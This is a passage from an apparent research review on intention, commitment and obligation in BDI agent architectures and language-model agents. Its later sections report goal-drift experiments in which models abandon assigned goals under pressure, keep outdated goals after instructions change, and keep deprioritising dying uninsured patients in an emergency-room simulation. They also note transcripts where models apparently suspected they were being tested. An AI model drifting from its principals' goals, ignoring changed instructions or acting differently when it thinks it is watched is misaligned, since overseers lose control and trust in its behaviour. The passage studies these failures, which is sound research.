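In one example, John has £600 and plans to buy a computer for £500 when he receives a £150 parking fine. He cannot afford both. If he is socially responsible, he pays the fine and gives up the new computer, though he may still be able to upgrade the old one with a cheaper hard disk. If he is socially irresponsible, he ignores the fine. In another example, John wants to build an extension and plant a large tree in his garden, and he has decided to rent a van for the tree because his car has broken down. He then learns that he ought to tell the local authority about the extension and ought not to block his neighbour's view. He can ignore both norms, or respect both and give up the tree and therefore the van. He can also compromise by informing the authority,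 which hardly affects his plans, and planting the tree anyway.

The extension shows that an obligation can change a plan without cancelling it. John still builds, but he must do one more thing first. The tree shows that when an obligation does cancel a plan, the agent should also drop the steps that served only that plan.

For the lunch, a designer could write the following priorities.

- help ≻ lunch ← nobody else is rescuing the child
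- return ≻ lunch ← the neighbour needs the dish today
- lunch ≻ return ← the neighbour can wait

The agent now handles the child, the lifeguard, the dish and the dinner party correctly, but it cannot handle a duty that the designer did not foresee. Under Sadri and colleagues' definition, the agent adopts a goal if the rules supporting it are preferred to any that support an incompatible goal. If no priority rule covers a conflict between goals, the agent may have no preferred goal.

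The agent must also revise its goals at the right time. In the original KGP model, a further set of rules determines what kind of step the agent takes next. Kakas and colleagues call these rules a cycle theory. They point out that most agent designs fix the sequence as observing, planning and acting, whereas a cycle theory can insert a revision of goals after an observation. Without that step, the agent would see the child and keep planning its route to the café.

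### Putting the plan aside

All of these designs treat the losing plan as finished. Broersen and colleagues end their 2001 paper with a case in which the agent resumes it. The agent intends to go on holiday, learns that its mother-in-law is in hospital, visits her, and then goes on holiday. To do this, it needs a schedule that stores the intention while the duty takes precedence.

A designer has to combine suspension with some order of priority, because suspension does not determine whether the obligation or the intention should win. It does reduce the harm from a wrong decision. If a BOID agent suspends a holiday to return a dish, it loses an hour and leaves later in the day.

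The lunch is harder to postpone than the holiday, because the friend will not be at the café all afternoon. An agent that stored "lunch" without a time could rescue the child, wait for the ambulance, and then go to the café at five o'clock, after the friend has left. Broersen and colleagues call this type of problem delayed stimulus response, in which the agent responds to something it observed earlier. They add that an agent may have to remove some old intentions from its schedule, but they leave the method for later work. At a minimum, each stored intention would need a time after which it is no longer worth pursuing.

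### Goals from desires, obligations and norms

In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg describe an agent that chooses its goals by weighing desires, obligations and norms. Obligations are owed to particular others, usually because of something the agent did, such as promising something or placing an order. Norms are more stable and abstract, and apply to the agent because it belongs to a group. The agent ranks possible situations by each kind of motive, using benefit to society for norms and the penalties for non-fulfilment for obligations. It combines these rankings to choose its goals, then forms intentions to achieve them.

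The main example is a software agent trying to buy a book for its owner. Through a series of accidents, the agent becomes obliged to buy three copies, but its owner wants only one and cannot spend more than $50.

| Supplier | Price | If the agent does not pay | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | probably a $10 cancellation fee | obligations |
| eBay | $35 | damage to its public reputation | norms |
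| El Cheapo | $28 | some hassle, and a private loss of reputation | desires |

Obligations favour Amazon because only Amazon charges a monetary penalty. The norm that public commitments come first favours eBay. The owner's desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo, which is still the cheapest at $38, including the penalty paid to Amazon.

There is no perfect way to combine such rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining several people's preferences can satisfy a short list of plausible requirements, one of which is that no single ranking should always determine the result. Dignum and colleagues cite later work showing that the same problem arises for a single agent's preferences, and they consider three ways around it.

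The simplest design drops that requirement and ranks the motives in a fixed order. An agent that puts obligations first is dutiful, one that puts norms first is social, and one that puts desires first is hedonistic. This design has the same problem as BOID. A social agent rescues the child because rescuing people is a norm, but it would also miss its lunch for any other norm.

A majority rule does worse. Under this rule, the agent chooses whatever at least two of the three motives favour. If it has promised to join its friend for lunch, its obligation and its desire both favour the lunch and only the norm favours helping the child, so the agent walks on. Dignum and colleagues defend this kind of result by arguing that an agent that chose to take on an obligation apparently regards it as more important than the norm. But the agent made its promise before it knew about the child. Without the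 promise, each option would have one motive in its favour and the rule would not settle the choice. The rule also makes the agent return the dish, because the duty to the neighbour and the norm of fulfilling one's obligations both favour returning it, and only the desire for lunch counts against it. Dignum and colleagues call their rules oversimplified and offer them only as an indication of what is needed.

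The remaining option is to measure all three motives on one scale. If the rescue is worth 1,000, the lunch 20 and returning the dish today 1, to use invented numbers, the agent makes the right choice in both cases. Dignum and colleagues object that fixed weights ignore circumstances. For instance, an extra $10 matters less to someone with a high income, and breaking an obligation matters more when the agent knows and likes the person it would let down.

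They also want an agent to have some commitment to its current goals, so that an alternative has to be much better before the agent switches. A designer could express this as a margin m:

value of the new goal − value of the current goal > m

If m is 10, an agent on its way to lunch stops for the child but not for a visit worth 25. If m is 4, it also stops for the visit. If m is 0, the current goal only breaks ties, which is roughly the weight Bratman gives an intention once someone reconsiders it. If m is larger than any possible difference, no duty displaces the plan, and the agent is simple-minded. Varying m makes firmness a matter of degree, which the four-letter orders cannot do, but the designer has to supply a value for every goal.

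In the book example, Dignum and colleagues' agent avoids the choice. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee, discovers that it can cancel its eBay bid because the seller misdescribed the book, and buys from El Cheapo. An agent that deliberates can sometimes remove a conflict by asking to be released from an obligation, as it might by phoning the neighbour about the dish.

### Removing forbidden outcomes

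Several designs use defeasible logic, in which rules hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. In *BIO Logical Agents*, Governatori and Rotolo (2007) use this logic to follow the BOID architecture and examine agents whose obligations prevail over their intentions. They conclude that such agents either require more complex computation or have philosophical drawbacks.

A later design changes what an intention is. In Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, an agent has ranked lists of acceptable outcomes. Alice's list for Saturday is

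saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch film

where ⊙ means "or, failing that". Her intention is the best outcome on the list that her beliefs do not rule out. Her social intention is the best one that neither her beliefs nor any norm rules out. If John is away, Alice intends to visit her parents. If he is at home but serving a sentence there, and the law forbids visitors for the first two months, her intention is still to visit John, but her social intention is to visit her parents.

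Governatori and colleagues prove that the time the method takes to compute these attitudes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. The method also gives the agent an alternative when a norm rules out its first choice, which an order of priority does not.

This design is weak in the lunch case because norms remove outcomes from the agent's list but do not add any. Suppose the list is lunch, then a walk in the park, then going home, and a norm forbids lunch while the child needs help. The agent forms the social intention to walk in the park. To make it rescue the child, the designer would have to add the rescue to the acceptable outcomes. A social agent never knowingly commits itself to anything forbidden, so a norm against keeping the dish any longer would also remove lunch from the list.

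The agent also has no earlier decision that a duty could displace, because it derives its intentions from its preferences, beliefs and norms each time. If Alice slightly changed her ranking on Saturday morning, her intention would change too, even if her parents were already expecting her. The design therefore lets norms take priority by giving up much of the stability that intentions were supposed to provide.

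### The duties that follow a broken duty

The symbol ⊙ can also connect obligations. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a driver who ought not to cause damage, ought to pay compensation if they do, and faces foreclosure if they do not pay. Each duty comes into force when the driver breaks the one before it. Al's duty to Bob would have the form

do Bob's task ⊙ tell Bob

In 2000 Frank Dignum and three colleagues devised the example of Al, who owes incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. Al's duty to tell Bob can reverse his choice between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty is 3 for failing to do Bob's task and 4 for failing to do Chris's. If Al compares only the two tasks, he does Chris's. But if he also fails to tell Bob, Bob will think him unreliable, which adds a penalty of 10. Failing Bob then carries a total penalty of 13, so Al does Bob's task instead.

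| Al's choice | He can reach Bob | He cannot reach Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do Chris's task | 3 | 13 |
| Do Bob's task | 4 | 4 |

The table is based on the assumptions that telling Bob has no downside and that Al can always reach Chris. If Al's phone works, he should do Chris's task and tell Bob; otherwise he should do Bob's task, even though it is less important.

Broersen and colleagues use the example to argue against a common way of resolving conflicts in other areas of artificial intelligence, such as fault diagnosis. Those methods define a conflict as a minimal set of statements that cannot all hold. For Al, this set contains only the two tasks. It excludes the duty to tell Bob, which decides the matter, so a method that uses only the minimal set will miss it. Their agent therefore builds complete extensions, which include everything that follows from each choice, before it selects one.

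This works only if the agent builds both extensions, which requires the duties to Chris and Bob to have equal priority. If the duty to Chris has a higher priority, the agent adds Chris's task, infers that it will not do Bob's, and then derives the duty to tell Bob, too late for that duty to influence the choice.

Ranking obligations and intentions together can also make an agent deliberate about a duty that conflicts with a plan. If the planned lunch and the duty to rescue the child have equal priority, the agent builds one extension in which it goes to lunch and ought to call an ambulance, and another in which it helps the child and ought to phone its friend. It can then compare the two as wholes. A BIOD agent builds only the first extension and a BOID agent only the second, so neither can make this comparison.

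The component that selects an extension must then choose correctly. Broersen and colleagues list several methods, such as preferring the extension with the most desires, but none takes into account how serious an unfulfilled duty is. They mention attaching gains and losses to the rules, as in the table above, but leave this for further research.

### Reasoning back from a purpose

Pandžić and colleagues also put obligations and intentions on the same level, but add the reasons behind them. Their design, BOID*, puts beliefs first, then obligations and intentions together, then desires. The designer can rank individual obligations and intentions within the shared level.

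In the original BOID, the rule "child → help" starts from something the agent has observed. If this rule has a higher priority than "promise → lunch", the agent makes the right choice, but nothing in its rules explains why. The promise and the child are facts that the agent has come across, and what makes the difference is that a life matters more than a broken promise. BOID* therefore adds rules that run in the opposite direction, from an anticipated purpose back to an act:

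- help ← save life
- lunch ← keep promises

An agent might have rules under which it ought to help in order to save a life, and ought to go to lunch in order to keep its promises. Some purposes need no further reason. Pandžić and colleagues call these projectives and write them with "true" on the right, as in "save life ← true".

Reasoning in this direction is called abduction. Someone who knows that birds fly and sees an animal flying may guess that it is a bird, but it could be a bat. An agent that reasons from a purpose to an act faces a similar uncertainty, because several acts may serve the same purpose.

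Reversing the rules also prevents a form of wishful thinking that ranking beliefs first does not. In another of Thomason's examples, an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes that it can have some only if some is available. Written as forward rules, the desire is "true → have decaf" and the belief is "have decaf → decaf available". An agent with no other information applies the desire, then the belief, and concludes that decaf is available because it wants some. Ranking beliefs first makes no difference, because the belief rule cannot apply until the desire rule has. In BOID*, the belief becomes "decaf available ← have decaf", which states a condition that the agent has to check.

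In BOID*, all obligations and desires run backwards from a purpose, while beliefs and intentions can run in either direction. Intentions need both directions because an agent forms an intention for a purpose and then treats it as settled when deciding what to do next.

### How BOID* revises an intention

The agent works out what to do in two stages. It first relies on its existing plans, then examines them.

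1. It applies its forward beliefs and prior intentions to what it has observed. This gives it a provisional set of goals. Obligations and desires take no part, except through the intentions that they led to earlier.
2. It identifies its strict beliefs, which are the conclusions that appear in every extension it can build from its beliefs alone.
3. It starts from each purpose and reasons back to the acts that would serve it and the conditions those acts require. The result is a chain, which it extends as far as its rules allow. It rejects a chain if it strictly believes that one of the conditions is false.
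4. It selects the chains with the highest priority.
5. It revises its intentions to fit the selected chains.

A prior intention has no special weight in the second stage. Pandžić and colleagues note that this agrees with Broome's view that an intention is not in itself a reason. So reconsidering can change the agent's plan, which it might not do in a simple-minded agent.

A plan for dinner illustrates how an agent forms new intentions. The agent wants to have dinner, needs to buy pasta to have dinner, and needs to go to the supermarket to buy pasta. It then adds three intentions in the reverse order: to go to the supermarket, to buy pasta if it goes there, and to have dinner if it buys pasta. In the next round, the first stage derives all three as goals.

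The agent can also form an intention that depends on a condition outside its control, such as to have decaf if some is available. If it strictly believes that none is available, and every way of having decaf requires some to be available, it forms the negative intention not to have decaf.

It gives up existing intentions in two ways. It deletes an intention if it strictly believes that a necessary condition is false. If an intention is still possible but conflicts with a selected chain, and no selected chain supports it, the agent keeps it and lowers its priority to 0. In symbols, the revised set of intentions is

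I* = I⁻ ∪ (I⁺ \ I)

where I is the original set, I⁻ is what remains after the deletions, and I⁺ is the original set with the new intentions added. The agent thus keeps what survives and adds what is new.

In Pandžić and colleagues' version of the test case, the agent has promised to meet its friend and has the prior intention "promise → lunch". It observes the child, but in the first stage it still derives "lunch" as a goal. In the second stage, it builds two chains:

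- true, keep promises, lunch, promise
- true, save life, help, child

The agent can either keep its lunch promise or help the child. The designer has ranked saving a life above keeping promises, so the agent chooses to help. It adds the intention "child → help" and lowers the priority of "promise → lunch" to 0. In the next round it helps the child.

The agent keeps its intention to have lunch, and can return to it once nobody is drowning and the intention to help no longer applies. The lower priority therefore works like the suspension in the holiday example and has the same fault. The intention does not specify a time, so the agent may return to it after the friend has gone home.

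The dish is a harder test. If the agent has promised to come to lunch, the designer can rank keeping that promise above returning the dish promptly, and the agent will still go to lunch. In the original test case, however, the agent made no promise and planned the lunch because it enjoys its friend's company. The chain behind the lunch therefore begins with a desire, which ranks below the obligation to return the dish, so the agent turns back, as a BOID agent would. Ranking intentions alongside obligations does not protect the plan, because the agent compares the motives at the start of each chain. The designer could avoid this by making the lunch an intention that needs no further reason, but then the agent would no longer represent why it wanted to go.

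### Gaps in the BOID* definitions

Some of the formal definitions do not produce the behaviour that Pandžić and colleagues describe. In the first stage, the agent applies the rule with the lowest priority number first, so an intention with priority 0 would come before all the other rules, assuming their numbers are positive. The agent would add "lunch", which would block "help", and the child would drown. The example shows the intended order, because saving a life has the higher number, and a designer could correct the error by making the first stage apply the highest number first. The definitions also do not give a priority number to a newly formed intention.

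A more serious difficulty is that the test of priority compares all purposes, even those that do not conflict. Read literally, it lets an agent that ranks saving lives first select only chains that lead to saving a life. A chain counts as possible unless the agent strictly believes that one of its conditions is false, and an agent that has seen no drowning child does not necessarily believe that there is none. The agent would therefore select only the rescue chain and never plan dinner. The designer would have to restrict the comparison to conflicting chains whose conditions the agent has some reason to think are true.

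The same restriction would help with duties that arise when another duty is broken. An agent that misses lunch to save a child ought to phone its friend. The original BOID can represent this as "¬lunch → phone", but BOID* does not allow obligations that run forwards. The designer could instead start from the purpose of keeping friends informed and reason back to the phone call and the condition that the agent is missing lunch. On the literal definition, however, this purpose ranks below saving a life, so the agent never forms the intention to phone, even though it could easily phone from the side of the pond.

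Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace their fixed priorities with rules that rank obligations above desires only in some situations. The normative KGP model already has such priorities, which would let an agent return the dish if the neighbour was waiting for it and otherwise go to lunch. BOID* would add the purpose behind each duty, which a designer could use to rank duties nobody had listed in advance. For example, an agent that had never encountered a child trapped in a car could work out from "save life" that it ought to help, provided it knew that breaking the window would save the child.

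The agent would still have to deliberate at the right moment. In BOID*, a duty can displace a plan only in the second stage. An agent that does not run that stage in every round therefore also needs an override that triggers when the agent sees a drowning child.

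## Commitment in agent programs and in language-model agents

An agent uses an order of priority to choose between conflicting goals. A running program also has to store the chosen goal, detect when to stop pursuing it, and respond when a plan gets stuck. How it does this largely determines how firm the agent's intentions are in practice.

### An intention as a stack of plans

In AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents that Rao published in 1996, the designer writes a library of plans. Each plan has an event it responds to, a condition under which it applies, and a list of steps. When an event occurs, the program chooses an applicable plan and begins it. If a step is itself a task, the program chooses a plan for that task and places it on top of the first. This stack of partly executed plans is the intention.

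An agent that intends to see a film might have a plan with three steps: travel to the cinema, buy a ticket and take a seat. Travelling is a task, so the program stacks a plan for catching the bus on top of the film plan. When the agent gets off the bus, the program removes the bus plan and moves on to buying the ticket. During the ride, the stack shows what the bus is for, because the film plan is directly underneath, but the program works only on the top plan.

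Sardina and Padgham point out in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007) that an AgentSpeak program can drop a whole intention as soon as it cannot take the next step. If the bus does not come, the agent might give up the film even though it could walk. Most working BDI systems instead look for another plan for the same task.

Now suppose the bus comes, and a friend on board gives the agent a spare ticket. The next task is "buy a ticket", and nothing in the program records that the purpose of buying a ticket was to have one. Unless the designer wrote a check into the plan, the agent buys a second ticket.

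The cinema might instead cancel the film during the ride, and the agent might learn of this from a message. The bus plan can still continue, so the agent stays on the bus and gives up only at the ticket desk. A BIOD agent would have dropped the goal of seeing the film the next time it worked out its goals, because its beliefs take priority over its intentions. The AgentSpeak agent has the same belief, but its program does not check that belief against the plans lower in the stack.

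### Goals with success and failure conditions

The CAN languages address these problems by storing a goal separately from the plans for achieving it. Sardina and Padgham's version, CANPLAN2, is the third in the series. It writes a goal as

Goal(φₛ, !e, φ_f)

where φₛ is the success condition, !e is the event that calls up plans, and φ_f is the failure condition. For the film, these could be "has seen the film", "see the film" and "the cinema has cancelled the film". The program handles such a goal as follows.

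- **Adopting:** It adopts the goal if the agent believes neither condition and the library contains a relevant plan. It keeps two copies of the set of plans, one to work through and one in reserve.
- **Ending:** It ends the goal when the agent comes to believe either condition, even if a plan is halfway through.
- **Switching plans:** If a plan gets stuck, it tries another from the working copy.
- **Restarting:** If the working copy offers no way forward and the agent believes neither condition, it restores the full set from the reserve.

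In each cycle, the program takes one step of one intention, takes in new information, and then checks the conditions of every active goal. The agent on the bus would therefore drop the goal of seeing the film, along with the bus plan, in the same cycle it learned of the cancellation. Sardina and Padgham prove that an agent that starts with no goal it believes achieved or failed will never end a cycle with such a goal. The two earlier CAN languages do not guarantee this.

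### One goal from adoption to abandonment

In Sardina and Padgham's example, an agent wants to quench its thirst and sets itself the subgoal of buying a can of soda. In the version here, it can get one from a vending machine or the shop counter. The subgoal succeeds if the agent has a soda and fails if the shop closes.

| What happens | What the program does |
|---|---|
| The shop is open and the agent has no soda. | It adopts the subgoal and tries the machine. |
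| The machine rejects the coin. | The machine plan is stuck, so it tries the counter. |
| The assistant has no soda. | It has run out of plans, so it restores both and tries the machine again. |
| The machine accepts the coin, then displays "sold out" and returns it. | It restores both plans again, but neither applies, so the subgoal is stuck. |
| The shop has bottled water. | It drops the soda and buys water. |

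An AgentSpeak agent could have given up on quenching its thirst when the machine rejected the first coin. An agent in one of the earlier CAN languages could have waited indefinitely for a soda delivery, because those languages keep a subgoal until it succeeds or meets its failure condition. The CANPLAN2 agent drops the soda goal because soda was only a means of quenching its thirst and water is available. If the shop had no water either, the agent would keep the soda goal and wait.

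The restart rule can make an agent repeat a plan that keeps failing. Suppose the machine takes the coin but delivers nothing and displays no message. The plan has finished without getting stuck, but the agent still has no soda, so the program restores both plans and may choose the machine again. The agent could keep inserting coins until it ran out. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge the risk of overcommitment and rely on the designer to write plans that apply only when there is good reason to expect them to work.

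They also prove that a CANPLAN2 agent drops a goal of this type only in the following circumstances.

- It believes that the goal has succeeded.
- It believes the failure condition.
- A goal higher in the same chain has succeeded or failed.
- The goal is stuck, and a higher goal has another plan that applies.
- The goal is part of a task that the program plans in advance, and no plan for that task would work.

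Sardina and Padgham call this strategy "flexible single-minded" and place it between single-minded and open-minded commitment.

### Where a duty could enter the program

Obligations do not appear in that list, but a designer can bring one in through the failure condition. In another of Sardina and Padgham's examples, adapted from Rao, an idle robot adopts the goal of cleaning a dirty room, with the failure condition that it has work. When work arrives, the robot stops cleaning, although it could still finish the room. In their theorem, the failure condition represents a belief that the goal is impossible, but here it works like the escape condition of a relativized goal. A designer could likewise add "the agent's mother needs a visit" to the failure condition for the film goal, but would again have to foresee each duty.

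CANPLAN2 adopts new goals without checking whether they conflict with current ones. If an agent already trying to see the film acquires the goal of visiting its mother at the same hour, it can take steps towards both and perhaps miss both. Sardina and Padgham suggest adding a test that admits a new goal only if it conflicts with no active goal. That would stop the agent from pursuing both, but it would also make the agent behave like a simple-minded one. The agent would reject the visit, whatever the reason for it, because it had adopted the goal of seeing the film first, and only the five circumstances above could release it from that goal.

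The language also has no way to suspend a goal. Under its other rules, the program could delete the rejected visit. The agent would visit its mother after the film only if something generated the goal again, such as a rule triggered by the belief that she still expects a visit.

### From stacks to task lists and tool calls

Many recent agents use a large language model, a program trained on text, to choose their actions. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened, then writes its next step. This step may be a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, carries out the call and stores the result.

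Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that language-model agents are intelligent agents in the established sense and that developers risk reinventing decades of research. He grants that a language model can break down an instruction that nobody planned for, whereas a traditional BDI agent has only the plans in its library. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a review, is more guarded about the comparison. It takes it as fairly clear that language models have no beliefs or desires in the human sense, but finds the BDI framework useful for structuring their behaviour. One system it describes, ChatBDI, attaches language models to Jason, a platform for AgentSpeak programs, so that the AgentSpeak program still manages the intentions.

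*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives a more detailed mapping, in which beliefs correspond to the agent's memory and its record of the world, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to structured plans, queued tool calls and workflows. Commitment corresponds to a guarded pipeline that continues through checked steps unless a trigger such as new evidence, a failed precondition or excessive risk makes the agent reconsider.

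Nowaczyk illustrates this with an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When one overheats, the model proposes fetching detailed temperature data, running a simulation and, if the risk is too high, reducing the vehicle's power. Other components check each step, and any failed check halts the sequence and alerts a person. The model only drafts the plan, while the surrounding software adopts it, monitors it and decides when to reopen it.

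Fan and Lan's (2026) review of 42 recent systems, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, sets a stricter test. A task stored in a field, or handed from one agent to another, counts as a BDI intention only if the runtime records why the commitment is still active and which events permit the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. For example, a task list might contain the entry "book cinema tickets: in progress" when the user mentions that their mother has had a fall. The entry doesn't specify whether the booking should still go ahead. The model reinterprets the entry at its next step, so it may keep the task in one call and drop it in the next.

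Fan and Lan propose storing a fuller record. For the film, with invented entries, it might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | see the film at eight |
| Rationale | spend the evening with a friend |
| Plan | book two seats, take the bus |
| Continue while | the friend can still come |
| Reconsider if | a relative needs urgent help |
| Authority | only the user may cancel |
| Status | active |

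A separate component, not the model, would enforce the record. Without enforcement, the entry under "reconsider if" would be one more sentence for the model to interpret. Fan and Lan therefore rate a stored intention lower than a rule that changes what the runtime does when a trigger occurs. Some experimental systems combining BDI with language models reach the higher level, but the review found none that combined all these functions in a form other runtimes could use. Fan and Lan describe the ratings, which one person assigned, as provisional. They have not yet shown that the fuller record improves behaviour, and they list stale commitments and constant switching among its possible failures.

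Their test may also be too strict. A plain AgentSpeak task doesn't record the state it is meant to bring about or the events that should end it, yet AgentSpeak is a standard BDI language. The test seems better suited to the intentions of BDI theory, or to CANPLAN2 goals, than to everything BDI programmers have called an intention.

Related work covers particular parts of the record. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal vocabulary for storing what justifies an intention and when it begins and ends. *DeepRewind* (2026) addresses research agents that settle on a hypothesis too early. It tracks which claims, plans and draft passages depend on a commitment, and undoes them when evidence invalidates that commitment. Wray and Laird's simulated pilots needed the same kind of link between a decision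 and the facts it was based on.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language-model agents keep a goal under pressure. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, it received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but no order to switch. The drift score is how far the share of the budget invested according to the goal fell below its level in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

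The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions just stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest condition it kept a few that it should have sold.

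To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. These results suggest that agents drift more because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour than because the original instructions are far back in the context. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive.

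Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted. They then had the other models continue, for ten quarters, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In another test, each model spent 15 quarters maximising profit. The experimenters then changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions and ran ten more quarters. "Thinking" versions of a model write out their reasoning before they act.

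| Model | Under pressure | Taking over a drifting run | After the goal is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | keeps the goal | returns to the goal | switches |
| GPT-5-mini | keeps the goal | returns to the goal | switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | keeps the goal | usually identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | keeps the goal | usually identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | switches |
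| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | keeps the goal | drifts further | switches |
| Qwen3-235B | keeps the goal | drifts further | keeps the old goal |

The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept the old goal after the reversal. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment with ten random variations, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are therefore better evidence about types of failure than about how current models behave.

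### Carrying on when the agent should stop

The reversal test shows a failure opposite to drift, in which an agent keeps maximising profit after its instructions have changed. The experimenters edited the instructions at the start of the record without announcing the change. Menon and colleagues say that the models may not have noticed it, or may have noticed and followed their earlier course anyway. The behaviour would resemble over-commitment, with an intention overriding a new instruction, only if the models had noticed the change.

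Some agents changed goals but left part of the old plan in place. In the temporary-goal tests, Menon and colleagues found that some models invested each new budget in the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. Arike and colleagues had observed the same pattern, although they had instructed the agents to sell. Dropping an intention does not undo what the agent has already done to pursue it. A CANPLAN2 program that dropped the goal of making a profit would also drop its plans for doing so, but it would sell the old shares only if a new goal required it.

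*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a test in which users did tell the agent about the change. Agents built on six models carried out tasks on websites, and partway through the user added a requirement, revised the request or withdrew part of it. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions or gave answers that did not fit the new request. Further messages from the user generally improved the agents' success rates, but unevenly. Many of these errors may come from poor record-keeping. For example, an agent may accept a change but fail to carry it out because it has lost track of what is in its shopping basket.

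People also persist with failing projects because of what they have already spent. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) calls this escalation of commitment and contrasts it with rational choice, in which people ignore money they cannot recover. Bratman's argument for stable plans does not depend on past spending, so it does not support this tendency.

The evidence is mixed on whether past investment makes language models more likely to continue a failing project. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the description mentioned past spending. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no such effect in the model gpt-oss-120B. It compared scenarios with and without a sentence about earlier investment, all of which stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective.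 The sentence made no difference in nine of twelve conditions, and the largest difference was 1.9 percentage points (about three answers in 160), compared with about 35 points in people.

That result may not apply to an agent in the middle of a long task. One explanation of escalation is that people feel responsible for a project they chose, but a model reading about someone else's investment did not make that choice. The scenarios also stated that stopping was better, whereas an agent doing a task would have to work that out itself.

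### What behaviour reveals about commitment

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines commitment in a way that an observer could try to apply from outside. An agent is committed to a goal if a measure called its intention quotient stays high from some point on, and falls significantly only when the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or no longer can. Because the second condition depends on the agent's beliefs, an observer who sees an agent abandon a goal still has to work out whether it gave in to pressure or concluded that it could no longer achieve the goal.

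Steady behaviour is also ambiguous, because it can come from commitment or from copying. Qwen3-235B kept its goal under pressure, but it also continued another model's drift and kept pursuing profit after the reversal. In all three tests it did what the agent in the record was already doing, so copying would explain its results without any lasting goal. Copying alone cannot explain the results of the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which continued the inherited drift but switched when its instructions changed.

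Arike and colleagues asked each model to state its goal at the end of a run, and models that drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal. The answers do not settle the matter, because each came from the same model reading the same record, and whatever distorted its trades could also have distorted its answer.

The experiments also test a different conflict from the one in the cinema example. In BOID terms, a goal that a user or developer assigns begins as an obligation, not an intention. An agent that resists the emails may just be ranking one instruction above other people's requests. Menon and colleagues measured such rankings separately by giving models one goal in the developer's instructions and the opposite goal in a message from the user. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer every time, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the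 user. These rankings predicted poorly which models drifted. This fits the distinction between an attitude's priority and how long it lasts.

Low drift is not always good behaviour either. In another simulation, Menon and colleagues had agents order the queue in an emergency room and told them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The agents were under pressure from messages urging them to treat the sickest first and from patient deaths, as each critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step. Most of the newer models largely kept to the insurance rule. An agent that moved a dying, uninsured patient to the front would have scored worse, even though it would have acted as the agent on its way to lunch should when it sees the drowning child.

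A low score in that test does not show whether the model overlooked the sick patients, considered them but put its instructions first, or treated the exercise as a test. Some transcripts from Menon and colleagues' experiments contained signs that a model suspected it was being evaluated. With a CANPLAN2 program, an observer could look up which condition ended a goal or find that none had occurred. Fan and Lan's record would allow something similar for a language-model agent if the runtime checked the conditions itself. If the model decided whether a patient's condition was a reason to reconsider, the record would show its decision but not how it reached it.
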